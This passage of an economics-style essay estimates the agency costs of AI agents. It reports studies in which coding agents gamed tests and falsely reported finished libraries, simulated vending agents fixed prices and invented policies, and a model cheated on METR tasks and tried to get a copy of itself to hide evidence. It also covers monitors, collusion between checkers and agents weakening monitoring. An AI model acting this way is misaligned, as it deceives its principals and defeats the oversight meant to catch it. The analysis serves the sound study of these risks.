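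Ma and colleagues wrote 222 tests of the table's behaviour. Because users can't click on a library, the tests ran on a small demonstration program that was supposed to use it. The researchers ran GitHub's Copilot coding agent 18 times, nine with Claude Opus 4.7 and nine with GPT-5.5. In six runs, the agent had no access to the tests. In another six, it could run them and was told to treat them as a development aid, not as the goal. In the other six, it could run them but wasn't given that instruction. When the agent could run the tests, it saw only their names and which ones had passed, not their code.

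All six runs without access to the tests produced a real but unfinished library, which passed between 148 and 189 of them. Eleven of the twelve runs with access used the tests, and each of these passed 221 or 222. But in seven of the eleven, at least one of the four features that Ma and colleagues audited worked only because the agent had written it directly into the demonstration program, and the library's version was missing or unused.

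They confirmed this by disabling features in the library. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed after the code that resizes columns was disabled. The same change in a Claude run broke 12 of the 29. Another GPT-5.5 run put everything into one file of 1,758 lines and produced no library, but the agent reported that it had implemented the table's components.

As the multitask theory predicts, even the four Claude runs with a working library left out things that the tests didn't cover. In the runs without the tests, Claude wrote 10 or 11 files of its own tests and the file needed to publish the library. It produced neither in any run where the tests were available.

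The agents could build a library, because they did so when the tests weren't available. Claude could also build one that passed every test. GPT-5.5 never did, and its only real library in the runs with tests available passed 161. It may have been unable to build one that passed them all, but that doesn't explain why it reported a complete library.

Ma and colleagues consider both deliberate gaming and incompetence. One GPT-5.5 agent wrote that it would "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", which sounds like deliberate gaming, but the false reports may mean that the agents didn't notice what was missing. A habit of treating passed tests as the end of the job would explain both the remark and the false reports, and Ma and colleagues ask whether training on test results could have created it. Researchers could help settle the question by warning some of the agents that an engineer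 would inspect the library.

The caution against treating the tests as the goal may have helped Claude, which had the problem in none of three runs with the caution and two of three without it. For GPT-5.5, the figures were two of three with the caution and all three without it. These are too few runs to show an effect, and the two sets of instructions also differed in other ways. The study shows that agents can fail like this on one task, but it isn't presented as a measure of how common the failure is.

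Agents sometimes submit work after seeing evidence that it is wrong. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examined 300 coding requests that agents had failed. In at least 43 of them (14%), the agent's own test results had already shown a failure in a test that also failed in the final check, and the agent's last mention of that test still reported a failure. These agents had the information they needed to report a problem, but they may have been unable to fix it, so the 14% figure doesn't measure shirking.

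### What a reviewer can find

A firm that counts only the faults its reviewers notice will underestimate how many there are. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI monitors could find decisions in software projects that the user should know about. In some projects, they deleted requirements from the task document, and the monitor had to identify what the program did that the document no longer specified. In other projects, they made changes that contradicted the document but passed every existing test. One such change replaced a rule that counted only exact matches as correct with a rule that also accepted answers of similar meaning. The program still ran, but its accuracy figure no longer measured the same thing.

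The researchers planted these omissions and substitutions, so the results show how well monitors work, not how often or why agents do such things. Sun and colleagues also used 100 real sessions between users and coding agents, some of which included decisions that users later objected to, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up. But they selected those sessions based on users' feedback, so the sessions can't show how often agents make such decisions either.

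All eight models tested as monitors fell well short of a perfect score. Grouping related actions in the evidence and linking each group to its source usually helped. If a monitor catches 60% of silent substitutions, raises no false alarms, and finds substitutions in 3% of an agent's jobs, the true rate is about 5%. A firm can make this correction only if it has planted some faults itself to measure how many its monitor misses.

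### Recommendations that depend on the user's wealth

An agent can also depart from a request because of what it knows about the user. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) ran 325,000 experiments on 13 models that recommended flights, health insurance and graduate programmes. They invented 32 users, half wealthy and half in financial trouble, and gave the models access to each user's profile or emails. Every user had the same 200 options in each category and made the same requests, such as "I have a meeting in Chicago".

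Eight of the models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every category with enough valid results. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gaps, at $198 for a flight and $284 a month for insurance. These gaps aren't necessarily agency costs, because a wealthy traveller who hasn't mentioned price may well want a better seat.

The case is clearer when the user asks for the cheapest flight. Given that request, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones. The gap was only about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, one of which had the largest gaps overall but mostly followed this explicit request. These are averages over five recommended flights, so a user who picked the cheapest of the five would lose less.

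Gemini 2.5 Flash was able to find cheap flights, since it found them for poor users. The airline didn't pay it to sell expensive ones, so it had nothing obvious to gain by misleading anyone. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that models may interpret "cheapest" in relation to what the user can afford. A numerical price limit nearly eliminated the gap for most of the more capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Those models improved when the instruction was clearer, without any threat of a check, which suggests a habit. But the agents rarely told wealthy users that they had weighed anything besides the price, so most of those users wouldn't have known to set a limit.

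A model can also seem to treat users fairly only because it lacks the ability to do otherwise. Among the smallest models, Qwen3.5-2B treated rich and poor users almost alike on flights, with a gap of $14, but it looked up their finances in only 30% of trials. A more capable version with the same disposition might have treated them differently. GPT-5-nano's $13 gap on flights is better evidence of good conduct, because the model retrieved the financial information and mostly didn't act on it.

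Blocking the users' financial details removed most of the gap, but blocking employment details while leaving the financial ones available increased GPT-5.5's insurance gap by 40%. The users were all fictional, and each made a single request. Priyanshu and colleagues didn't test an instruction to ignore wealth.

### Misconduct in a simulated business

The evidence for strategic choice is stronger when misconduct helps an agent reach its goal. Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School had 20 AI models each run a simulated vending machine business for a year, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble*. The agents started with $500 and had to find suppliers, set prices and deal with customers. The researchers told them to maximise profit, and neither encouraged nor forbade cutting corners.

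Some agents refused refunds by claiming that defects were normal variation, or invented company policies to avoid accepting returns. When four agents shared a market and could email one another, some of them fixed prices. Three formed a cartel called the Bay Street Triumvirate, which broke up after one member discovered that another was undercutting the agreed prices.

The agents' handling of refunds also resembled ordinary shirking. The simulation charged agents for the text they generated, including their reasoning, so thinking about a complaint cost money. In their reasoning logs, they went from weighing refund requests carefully to dismissing most of them, often without reading them properly.

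Soltes told the Harvard Gazette that the misconduct "was deliberately done by agents to maximize profitability". The logs support this claim, as far as a model's written reasoning can be trusted. A run in which the agents expected someone to review refunds would be better evidence. The research is still a working paper under peer review, and the published account describes the kinds of misconduct but not how often each occurred.

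It is less clear that the agents betrayed their principal, because they were pursuing the goal they were given. An owner who wanted lawful profit would lose from price-fixing, through fines and angry customers. If the owner didn't mind price-fixing, customers would bear most of the cost. Either way, profit alone is a poor measure of how well such an agent is working. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that in a later run by Andon Labs, which collaborated with Soltes and Jung, Claude Opus 5 set a record average final balance of $11,182 while fabricating bids from suppliers.

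### When cheating hides what a model can do

Researchers need to know what a model can do to decide whether a failure comes from inability, and cheating makes that hard to measure. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's time, that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

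METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software setup. The result therefore depended on how it scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

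The spread comes from how cheating is scored. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% (three of six) if the four tasks are left out. The model's honest ability could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, because nobody knows how many of the four tasks it could have solved without cheating.

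Counting cheating as failure, which is METR's usual practice, measures what the model achieves under those conditions. It may understate what the model could do if it tried to solve every task honestly. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which explains the very wide interval. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

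Extracting hidden source code takes skill, so it is much more than carelessness. It could still be a trained habit of finding the easiest route to a high score, and the model may have cheated on some tasks because it couldn't solve them. METR adds that the wording of the task and the accompanying instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

Concealment points more towards strategy. METR reports that in some of the incidents OpenAI shared with it, the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring of AI systems during ordinary engineering work, and it couldn't yet tell whether the agents had misunderstood the monitoring's purpose or tended to evade it.

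METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because a developer that catches this much would probably also catch something worse. METR would worry more if a later model showed far fewer faults, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. GPT-5.6 Sol already reasoned about the environment METR was testing it in. A low rate of observed misconduct is therefore reassuring only if separate evidence shows that the monitoring still works.

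## Estimating the total loss

Experiments show how often an agent misbehaves on a chosen task, but a firm or government may want to know how much all such lapses cost in a year. Nobody has measured that total for AI agents. A rough estimate requires five quantities for delegated work and an allowance for work that people don't delegate.

### The accounting formula

For delegated work,

*yearly loss = V × [f × l × (1 − k) + m]*,

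where

- *V* is what a year's delegated work would be worth if the agents did it as their principals wanted;
- *f* is the share of tasks on which an agent departs from those wishes;
- *l* is the average share of a task's value lost when that happens;
- *k* is the share of this loss that checks catch and repair;
- *m* is the cost of checking, as a share of *V*.

The first part of the bracket is the residual loss and the second is the monitoring cost. For a rough estimate, a firm can add bonding costs, such as delays caused by restrictions, to *m*.

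Suppose a country's firms delegate work worth $1 trillion a year. If the agents go wrong on 10% of tasks and lose 20% of the value of each of those, the loss is $20 billion. Checks recover half of that, leaving a residual loss of $10 billion. If checking costs 2% of the work's value, or $20 billion, the total loss is $30 billion, or 3% of the value delegated.

These firms spend $20 billion on checks that recover only $10 billion. That spending makes sense if checks also prevent lapses, as the audits of Indonesian road projects did. If checks prevented none, the firms would lose only $20 billion in total without them. With these numbers, checks are worth their cost if agents would otherwise go wrong on more than 15% of tasks. Firms may also have to check for ordinary mistakes anyway, in which case *m* should include only the extra checking.

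The loss can be more than 100% of a task's value, because a bad job may do more harm than no job. In the hundred-contract example, a reading is worth about $20, which is what staff would charge, and a lapse costs $100 even with the restriction in place, so *l* is 500%. With *f* at 4%, *k* at 50% and *m* at 7.5%, the formula gives the same $350 as before.

Firms can also get the estimate wrong by using their AI spending as *V*, because an agent that uses $3 of computing to do a $100 job can lose the firm far more than $3.

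### Which input matters most

The three cases below are illustrations, not estimates.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks affected (*f*) | 5% | 10% | 30% |
| Value lost per affected task (*l*) | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Share caught and repaired (*k*) | 70% | 50% | 20% |
| Checking cost (*m*) | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |
| Residual loss on $1 trillion | $1.5 billion | $10 billion | $96 billion |
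| Checking cost on $1 trillion | $5 billion | $20 billion | $50 billion |
| Total | $6.5 billion | $30 billion | $146 billion |

Before any repairs, the agents lose 0.5%, 2% and 12% of the work's value. The estate agents' 3.7% is between 2% and 12%, and the share missing from the Indonesian roads was above 12%.

The next table starts from the middle case and changes one input at a time to its low or high value.

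| Input changed | Total with the low-case value | Total with the high-case value |
|---|---|---|
| *f* | $25 billion | $50 billion |
| *l* | $25 billion | $40 billion |
| *k* | $26 billion | $36 billion |
| *m* | $15 billion | $60 billion |

The cost of checking matters most here, but that depends on the starting point. In the high case, cutting *f* to 5% reduces the total from $146 billion to $66 billion, while cutting *m* to 0.5% reduces it only to $101 billion. In general, a given percentage change in *m* affects the total more than the same change in *f* or *l* when firms spend more on checking than they lose despite it.

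The residual loss is also the harder part to estimate, because errors in its inputs multiply. If *f*, *l* and the share that escapes repair are each twice as high as a firm believes, its residual loss is eight times its estimate.

Software can make some checks very cheap. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that the AI developer Anthropic cut the computing overhead of one set of automated safety checks from 23% to about 1%. Anthropic ran a light check on everything and a more intensive analysis only on what the light check flagged. These percentages are shares of computing, so we have to convert them to shares of the work's value, *V*, before using them in the formula. If computing costs 5% of *V*, the overhead fell from about 1.2% of *V* to 0.05%.

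Human review is much more expensive. If an agent does a job that would take a person four hours, and someone on the same wage spends 15 minutes reviewing it, the review costs about 6% of the job's value. Reviewing a third of the jobs would bring *m* down to about 2%, but *k* would probably fall too.

### When reviewers can't keep up

A software company's records show how people's share of the checking can shrink as AI increases output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a firm whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling output with AI within a year. The firm counted pull requests, which are batches of code changes submitted for review before being added to the main program. These rose from about 21 a month per active developer in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026.

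The company's total volume grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any person other than the author reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives a rough picture:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
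| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by a person | 11 | 99 |

People therefore reviewed more code than before, but the amount they didn't review grew about ninefold. Automated reviewers checked much of this code, and the share of pull requests they reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

It is unclear whether *k* fell. The company merged about the same share of pull requests as before and didn't reverse a larger share of them afterwards. Automated review may have caught what people used to catch, or the earlier human reviews may have caught little. Reviewers who approved without comment may also have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong. But He and colleagues warn that reversals miss many defects and long-term maintenance problems, so the reversal rate can rule out only a sudden drop in quality. Planting faults, as Sun and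 colleagues did to test AI monitors, would measure *k* more directly.

The decline in human review may also have causes other than AI. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, those the company labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review than the rest. A general shortage of reviewers could explain this, but so could a deliberate change of policy, since the company had begun to approve some changes automatically. The evidence also comes from only one company, which had unlimited budgets for AI tools and didn't assign them at random.

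Evidence from open-source AI projects is also mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and finds that people reviewed traceably AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the data by contributor removes the gap, so a few prolific users of AI may account for most of it.

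Even if *k* holds up at first, it could fall later. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising AI agents erodes the skills supervision requires, because people get less practice at the work and tire of approving one request after another. It is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation, so it doesn't establish how fast *k* might fall. In the middle case, a fall from 50% to 20% would add $6 billion a year to the loss.

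### More code than finished software

Estimating *V* is difficult too, because agents can produce a lot of work that never becomes useful. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. With all the AI tools studied, developers made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases.

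The 180% increase in commits includes those by agents that work on their own, while the release figure leaves those agents out because they can't publish releases themselves. A fairer comparison leaves them out of both figures, which gives 140% more commits and 30% more releases. A firm that valued its developers' output by counting commits would put it at 2.4 times the old level, when releases had risen to only 1.3 times their old level.

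Demirer and colleagues attribute most of this gap to human bottlenecks, because someone still has to review the code, test it and decide when to publish. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, so extra AI output can do little to replace the human effort needed at the next stage. If reviewers are the bottleneck, faster checking could be worth more than the reviewers' wages, because it would also release work waiting for them.

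But several other things could widen the gap:

- Releases take time, and the study followed developers for only about 30 weeks after they adopted a tool.
- A release may contain more improvements than it used to, so counting releases could understate the gain.
- The release figure covers only developers who had published one shortly before adopting AI, a much smaller group than the one behind the commit figure.
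- Developers may use AI for experiments they never intended to publish.

Apple's app store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet the researchers found that new apps' combined use in their first three months didn't rise in any store where they could measure it. The additional apps may be poor, or users may not have had time to find and try them. Neither explanation would make the lack of growth in use an agency cost, since an agent can follow its instructions perfectly and still produce an app nobody needs.

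### Work that nobody delegates

The formula leaves out tasks that people don't give to AI agents because checking the results would cost too much. Suppose this work costs $200 billion a year when people do it, and perfectly obedient agents could do it for 30% less. The lost saving is $60 billion a year, which raises the total in the middle case from $30 billion to $90 billion. The full $200 billion isn't counted as a loss because people still do the work.

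A firm can still delegate some tasks it can't afford to check. With *f* at 10% and *l* at 20%, unchecked agents would lose 2% of the work's value and save 30%, so the firm should delegate. It should hold the work back only if an average lapse cost more than three times the task's value, or if it knew so little about *f* that it feared losses on that scale.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect firms to go ahead in such cases. In their theoretical model, firms deploy agents unchecked where automation is cheap and verification isn't, and part of the damage falls on others. They calculate the resulting "resource leak" as

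*X = (1 − τ)(1 − s)A*,

where *A* is the amount of agent labour, *s* the share that people can afford to verify and *τ* how closely the agents follow human intent. If *A* is worth $1 trillion, *τ* is 98% and *s* is 50%, the leak is $10 billion, the same as the residual loss in the middle case. But this formula assumes that verified work loses nothing, and it leaves out the cost of checking.

The person who decides whether to check may also bear little of the loss. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task himself, delegate it to AI and check the result, or delegate it unchecked. In its illustrative numbers, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. If the worker finds the task a burden worth 4 units, delegating it unchecked saves him those 4 units but loses him 1.4 through the lower success rate, a net gain of 2.6. His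 employer loses 2.6 from the extra failures and gains only 1.2 from his saved effort, a net loss of 1.4. Work the employer would prefer to keep from AI may therefore end up in *V* unchecked.

### Who gets the lost value

The estimate so far includes only principals' losses. People as a whole may lose less, because some of what a principal loses can become someone else's income. The table shows where $100 goes in five invented cases.

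| What happens | Principal loses | People as a whole lose |
|---|---|---|
| An employer pays a clerk a $100 premium to deter shirking | $100 | $0 |
| A clerk skips $100 of work and enjoys free time worth $40 to him | $100 | $60 |
| An AI agent overpays a supplier by $100 | $100 | $0 |
| An AI agent uses $100 of computing on something nobody wanted | $100 | $100 |
| An AI agent takes $100 and spends it on computing for its own ends | $100 | $100 |

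The clerk's premium is a rent, but it is still income to a person, who can spend it on his family. When an AI agent buys computing for its own ends, the seller is paid, but other people can't use those machines during that time. An AI's rent can therefore be a full loss to people, even if the same rent paid to a worker would only be a transfer. This accounting includes only people's welfare. If AI systems had experiences that mattered morally, their gains would count too, as the clerk's free time does.

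In the fourth case, the agent gains nothing it could use later. The computing is wasted, and the loss can't exceed the computing bill. At the company studied by He and colleagues, spending on its main AI coding tool reached $856 per developer in April 2026. If a tenth of that went to unwanted work, the company would have wasted about $86 per developer that month. If the machines would otherwise have stood idle, society would lose little more than the electricity.

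An agent that keeps what it takes could do more damage over time. People lose no goods while the money sits in an account, but if the agent invests $100 at 5% a year, it can buy $265 worth of goods after 20 years. To do this, the agent must have lasting aims and control over property, and ordinary lapses such as skipped annexes involve neither.

Catalini and colleagues subtract the whole leak from what people can consume or invest. That is right for wasted computing and resources an AI keeps for its own ends, but would overstate people's loss when an agent overpays a supplier.

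### A lasting drain and a catastrophe

A steady loss of this kind can be compared with the risk that AI agents cause a catastrophe. Let *W* be the present value of all future output, with later years discounted. If a drain takes a share *d* of output every year forever, people lose *dW*. If there is a probability *d* of losing everything at once, the expected loss is also *dW*. This holds for any growth and discount rates that keep *W* finite, because the drain takes the same share of every year's output.

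The loss has to be measured as a share of all output, not just of delegated work. If the $30 billion in the middle case were entirely a loss to people, it would be 0.03% of a $100 trillion world economy. The expected loss of output would be the same as from a 0.03% chance of immediate and total ruin. If agents did half the world's work and lost the same 3% of its value, the equivalent chance would be 1.5%.

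These are one-off probabilities. A risk that recurs every year is much worse, because people face it again each year that they survive. If the yearly risk is *h*, and the discount rate exceeds the growth rate by *n*, the equivalent permanent drain is

*d = h/(h + n)*.

With *n* at 2%, a risk of one in a thousand each year is as bad as losing 4.8% of output for ever.

Measuring both dangers by lost output leaves out most of the harm a catastrophe would do. Losing 3% of output would make people poorer, and some might die as a result, but a catastrophe that ended all output would presumably kill nearly everyone. Output also matters more to people when they have less of it. If well-being rises with the square root of output, losing 3% of output for certain lowers well-being by about 1.5%, while a 3% chance of losing all output lowers expected well-being by 3%, about twice as much, even without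 counting the deaths.

A catastrophe of this kind is also irreversible, whereas people may be able to stop a drain. If they stop it after *T* years, the total loss is a fraction 1 − e^(−*nT*) of the loss from a permanent drain. With *n* still at 2%, that fraction is 18% for a drain that lasts ten years, so losing 3% of output for a decade is equivalent to losing about 0.5% for ever. But people have to notice the drain before they can stop it, and if it lasts a century, the fraction rises to 86%.

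## How small losses add up through chains and copies of agents

The formula for the yearly loss treats each task as the work of one agent. But agents often pass work to other agents, and thousands of them may run on the same model. Each extra step in a chain tends to raise the average loss. Copies of one model can have the same average loss as a mixed group of agents, but they are more likely to fail all at once.

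### Losses along a chain

In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, Williamson (1967) modelled a company in which each layer carries out only a fraction *a* of what the layer above intends. With *n* layers below the principal, the share of the principal's intentions that survives is

*aⁿ*.

Suppose *a* is 0.95, so each layer loses 5% of what reaches it. If a check at each layer restores 80% of what that layer lost, the loss per layer falls to 1% and *a* rises to 0.99.

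| Layers below the principal | Delivered without checks (*a* = 0.95) | Delivered with checks (*a* = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |

An inspector who looked at any single layer would find it doing 95% of what it was told and might see no reason for concern.

Williamson took the idea from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and drawings from one person to the next. In one experiment, eighteen people redrew a picture of an owl, each copying the previous drawing, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015, *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*). People in such experiments often believed they had passed on everything important. Williamson therefore expected losses even in a company where everyone shares the boss's aims,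 and larger losses where they don't.

The same thing could easily happen to a firm's instructions to its AI agents. Suppose a manager asks for a list of every contract whose annex allows a price rise above 3%. A planning agent shortens this to "check the renewal terms and flag large price rises", and the next agent tells a third to "flag large price rises". The third agent can follow its instructions perfectly without opening an annex.

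Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn defend multiplying the fractions, because a layer can damage only what reaches it intact. But multiplying is correct only if each layer also loses something new. If ten copies of one model all ignore annexes, which make up 5% of the material, the first copy drops them and the other nine lose nothing more, so the chain still delivers 95%. Ten layers that each lose 5% could therefore deliver from about 60% to 95%, depending on how much their faults overlap.

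The firm could instead make a single check at the end. If that check restored 80% of everything the ten layers had lost, the chain would deliver 92%, slightly more than with ten separate checks. Restoring that much at the end is harder, because later agents may have built on an early mistake. The checker would also have to compare the result with the manager's original request, since the last agent's instructions may already be wrong.

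A firm can check every layer only if it controls the whole chain. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) distinguishes systems that one organisation governs from those in which several organisations' agents interact, either under shared rules or on the open internet with no common authority. If a buyer's agent relies on a summary by a supplier's agent, the buyer can examine the summary but can't add a check inside the supplier's system.

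### Why some hierarchies can keep growing

Williamson argued that these losses limit the size of firms. Suppose a worker produces $100,000 a year if the owner's intentions reach her intact, and costs $70,000 including a share of the managers' pay. Each manager supervises five people, and *a* is 0.95. With six layers below the owner, the firm has 15,625 workers who produce about $73,500 each, for a profit of about $55 million. A seventh layer would multiply the workforce by five, but each worker would produce only about $69,800, so the firm would lose money. With *a* at 0.99, the firm wouldn't lose money until the 36th layer, when it would need far more workers than there are people. Fairly cheap checks can therefore remove the limit in practice.

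Calvo and Wellisz (1978) replied in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm* that control needn't decline as layers are added. In their model, supervisors' only job is to watch the people below them, and employees lose pay for any time they are found to have shirked. Mookherjee (2009) explains in *Incentives in Hierarchies* why such a firm can grow without limit. The owner can use the same pay and the same rate of checking at every layer, so workers at the bottom try as hard as they would if she watched them herself.

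In an invented example, a worker who never shirks produces $100,000 a year. The owner can supervise five employees, who each cost $50,000 and work 80% of the time. Supervisors also work only 80% of the time, so each can keep only four people working at that rate.

| Layers of employees | Supervisors | Production workers | Share of time each works | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 80% | $150,000 |
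| 2 | 5 | 20 | 80% | $350,000 |
| 3 | 25 | 80 | 80% | $1,150,000 |

Wages for the extra layers of supervisors reduce the owner's profit per production worker from $30,000 to about $14,400. Adding more layers never reduces it below about $13,300.

This result depends on checks being unpredictable. If employees know exactly when someone will check, they work only at those times. Every hour of work then requires an hour of supervision, the supervisors need just as much supervision, and the owner soon runs out of time. AI agents that can recognise a check would create the same problem.

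Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject the argument and cite a 1981 paper by Camacho and White as a mathematical refutation, but Mookherjee reports that later models with more realistic supervision reached the same conclusion as the original argument. Even if the mathematics is right, the model leaves out Bartlett's problem, because its supervisors never pass on instructions.

Qian (1994) combined the two approaches in *Incentives and Loss of Control in an Optimal Hierarchy*. In his model, the firm's output depends on the product of every layer's effort. If pay and supervision can get full effort from everyone, each layer multiplies output by one and the firm can grow without limit. If nobody gives full effort, each layer multiplies output by less than one, and the losses build up as Williamson described. Mookherjee objects that Qian doesn't explain why a supervisor's effort should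 matter beyond its effect on the people below.

AI agents that rewrite instructions or combine other agents' results provide such a reason, because their own mistakes change the work. An agent that only checks work makes the chain more expensive to run but doesn't distort what passes through it. A firm may therefore do better to give every agent the manager's original request than to let each agent paraphrase it for the next. Qian also found that effort and pay should fall from the top of a hierarchy to the bottom. By analogy, a firm that can afford only one excellent model should probably use it to plan the work, because a planning mistake affects everything below it.

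### Who checks the checker

Rauba and colleagues propose treating systems of AI agents as principal-agent problems even when the principal is a model that divides up a task, assigns the parts and combines the results. Unlike a person, a supervising model can run for longer if there is more to read. But its context window is limited too, and models tend to lose information in long texts, so it can't keep track of everything its subordinate agents have seen.

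Williamson's model suggests that gaps in knowledge can do harm even when agents report truthfully and share the principal's aims, because an honest summary can still leave out what mattered.

Their proposal is more useful for distinguishing kinds of scheming. If an agent is already secretly working against its principal, the problem is hidden action, which calls for monitoring. If it behaves well to win trust that it can exploit later, the problem is hidden information, which calls for tests that can tell it from a trustworthy agent before it receives more power.

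Rauba and colleagues recommend restricting what agents can do and rewarding them for doing what the principal wants. Restrictions are more dependable than rewards for any model that has already been trained, including a supervising model.

In 1972, the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz proposed that the person who monitors a team should keep whatever is left after paying everyone else. A monitor who keeps the profit loses money when he overlooks shirking, so nobody else has to watch him. An AI model can't usefully own the profit, but the company that supplies it can bear the losses. Suppose an extra check costs the supplier $80 and would catch one more unread annex, which would otherwise cost the client $150. A supplier on a flat fee saves $80 by skipping the check, but a supplier that has to compensate the client for missed annexes saves $70 by doing it. Compensation works only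 if the client eventually discovers the lapse and the supplier can afford to pay.

Most monitors don't own the result, and they may side with the people they monitor. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) imagines an engineer who inspects a sample of a worker's output for faulty pieces. An engineer on a flat salary has no reason to lie. But if the worker can do him favours in return, both gain when he reports few faults. In the extreme case where the firm has no other information about quality, the engineer's reports become useless and the firm shouldn't hire him.

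The favours are rarely money, which would be too easy to trace. Workers can reward a foreman by not striking or complaining, and defence contractors can offer jobs to the officials who dealt with them.

In the version of the model Mookherjee describes, the supervisor can suppress evidence but can't invent it. The firm can keep him honest by paying him at least as much for evidence as the worker would pay to hide it. A worker facing the $50 penalty from the deterrence example would pay up to $50 for silence, so the reward must be at least $50. Heavier penalties let the firm check less often, but they also raise the reward it must offer the supervisor. If the supervisor doesn't mind risk, the firm can lower his salary by the average reward and lose nothing. If he could invent evidence, however, the reward would encourage false accusations. An AI supervisor's reports should therefore be based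 on logs that neither it nor the worker can alter.

Tirole also suggests rotating supervisors and using outside auditors, because people find it easier to keep exchanging favours in a long relationship. A firm can easily do this with AI by starting a new copy of the checker for every task, with no memory of earlier tasks, and preventing it from exchanging messages with the worker.

But two copies of one model may not need a deal. If training has taught both to accept summaries that look complete, the checker will approve the worker's omission without any message or favour. Isolating the copies from each other doesn't prevent this, though it might have helped in the incidents METR described, in which a model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. The nearest equivalent to an outside auditor is a checker built on a different model. Mookherjee describes a theoretical example in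 which collusion limits a firm's growth, and another without that limit, in which supervisors with overlapping duties check one another's reports. Overlapping checks by different models might help AI systems in the same way, as long as the models don't make the same mistakes.

### Faults that many agents share

Even agents that never exchange work can fail together. Suppose each of *n* agents has losses with variance *σ²*, a measure of how widely they vary, and the losses of any two agents have correlation *r*. The correlation is zero if one agent's losses reveal nothing about the other's, and one if they always rise and fall together. The variance of the average loss is then

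*σ²[1/n + (1 − 1/n)r]*.

As *n* grows, this approaches *rσ²*. Independent losses average out, but shared ones don't.

Suppose each agent has a 10% chance each month of a lapse that costs $100. The expected loss is $10 per agent per month, however correlated the lapses are. The table shows the standard deviation of the average loss per agent, which indicates how far a typical month differs from $10.

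| Number of agents | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30.00 | $30.00 |
| 10 | $9.49 | $18.25 |
| 1,000 | $0.95 | $16.45 |
| No limit | $0 | $16.43 |

With a correlation of 0.3, a thousand agents average out their losses no better than three or four independent ones would.

If the thousand agents are independent, the firm will see between 70 and 130 lapses in almost every month. With a correlation of 0.3, one possible pattern is that 4.5% of agents have a lapse in nine months out of ten and 59% do in the tenth. The bad month might come when suppliers adopt a new document format that the model misreads. In this pattern, the firm loses about $4,500 in an ordinary month and $59,000 in a bad one.

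If bad months occur at random, a nine-month trial has a 39% chance of missing them entirely. If it does, the firm would conclude that lapses are less than half as common as they are. Adding more copies of the agent to the trial would hardly help. The firm would learn more by running the trial for longer or by testing the agents on unusual documents.

Correlation doesn't change the average number of lapses, but it can raise the average loss after repairs. Suppose the firm's staff can repair 150 lapses a month. If the agents are independent, the staff can practically always repair every lapse. If they are correlated, about 443 lapses go unrepaired in each bad month, which costs the firm an average of about $4,400 a month. A supplier that promises to compensate its clients has a similar problem, because a fault in its checker could bring claims from all of them at once.

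### How often models make the same mistakes

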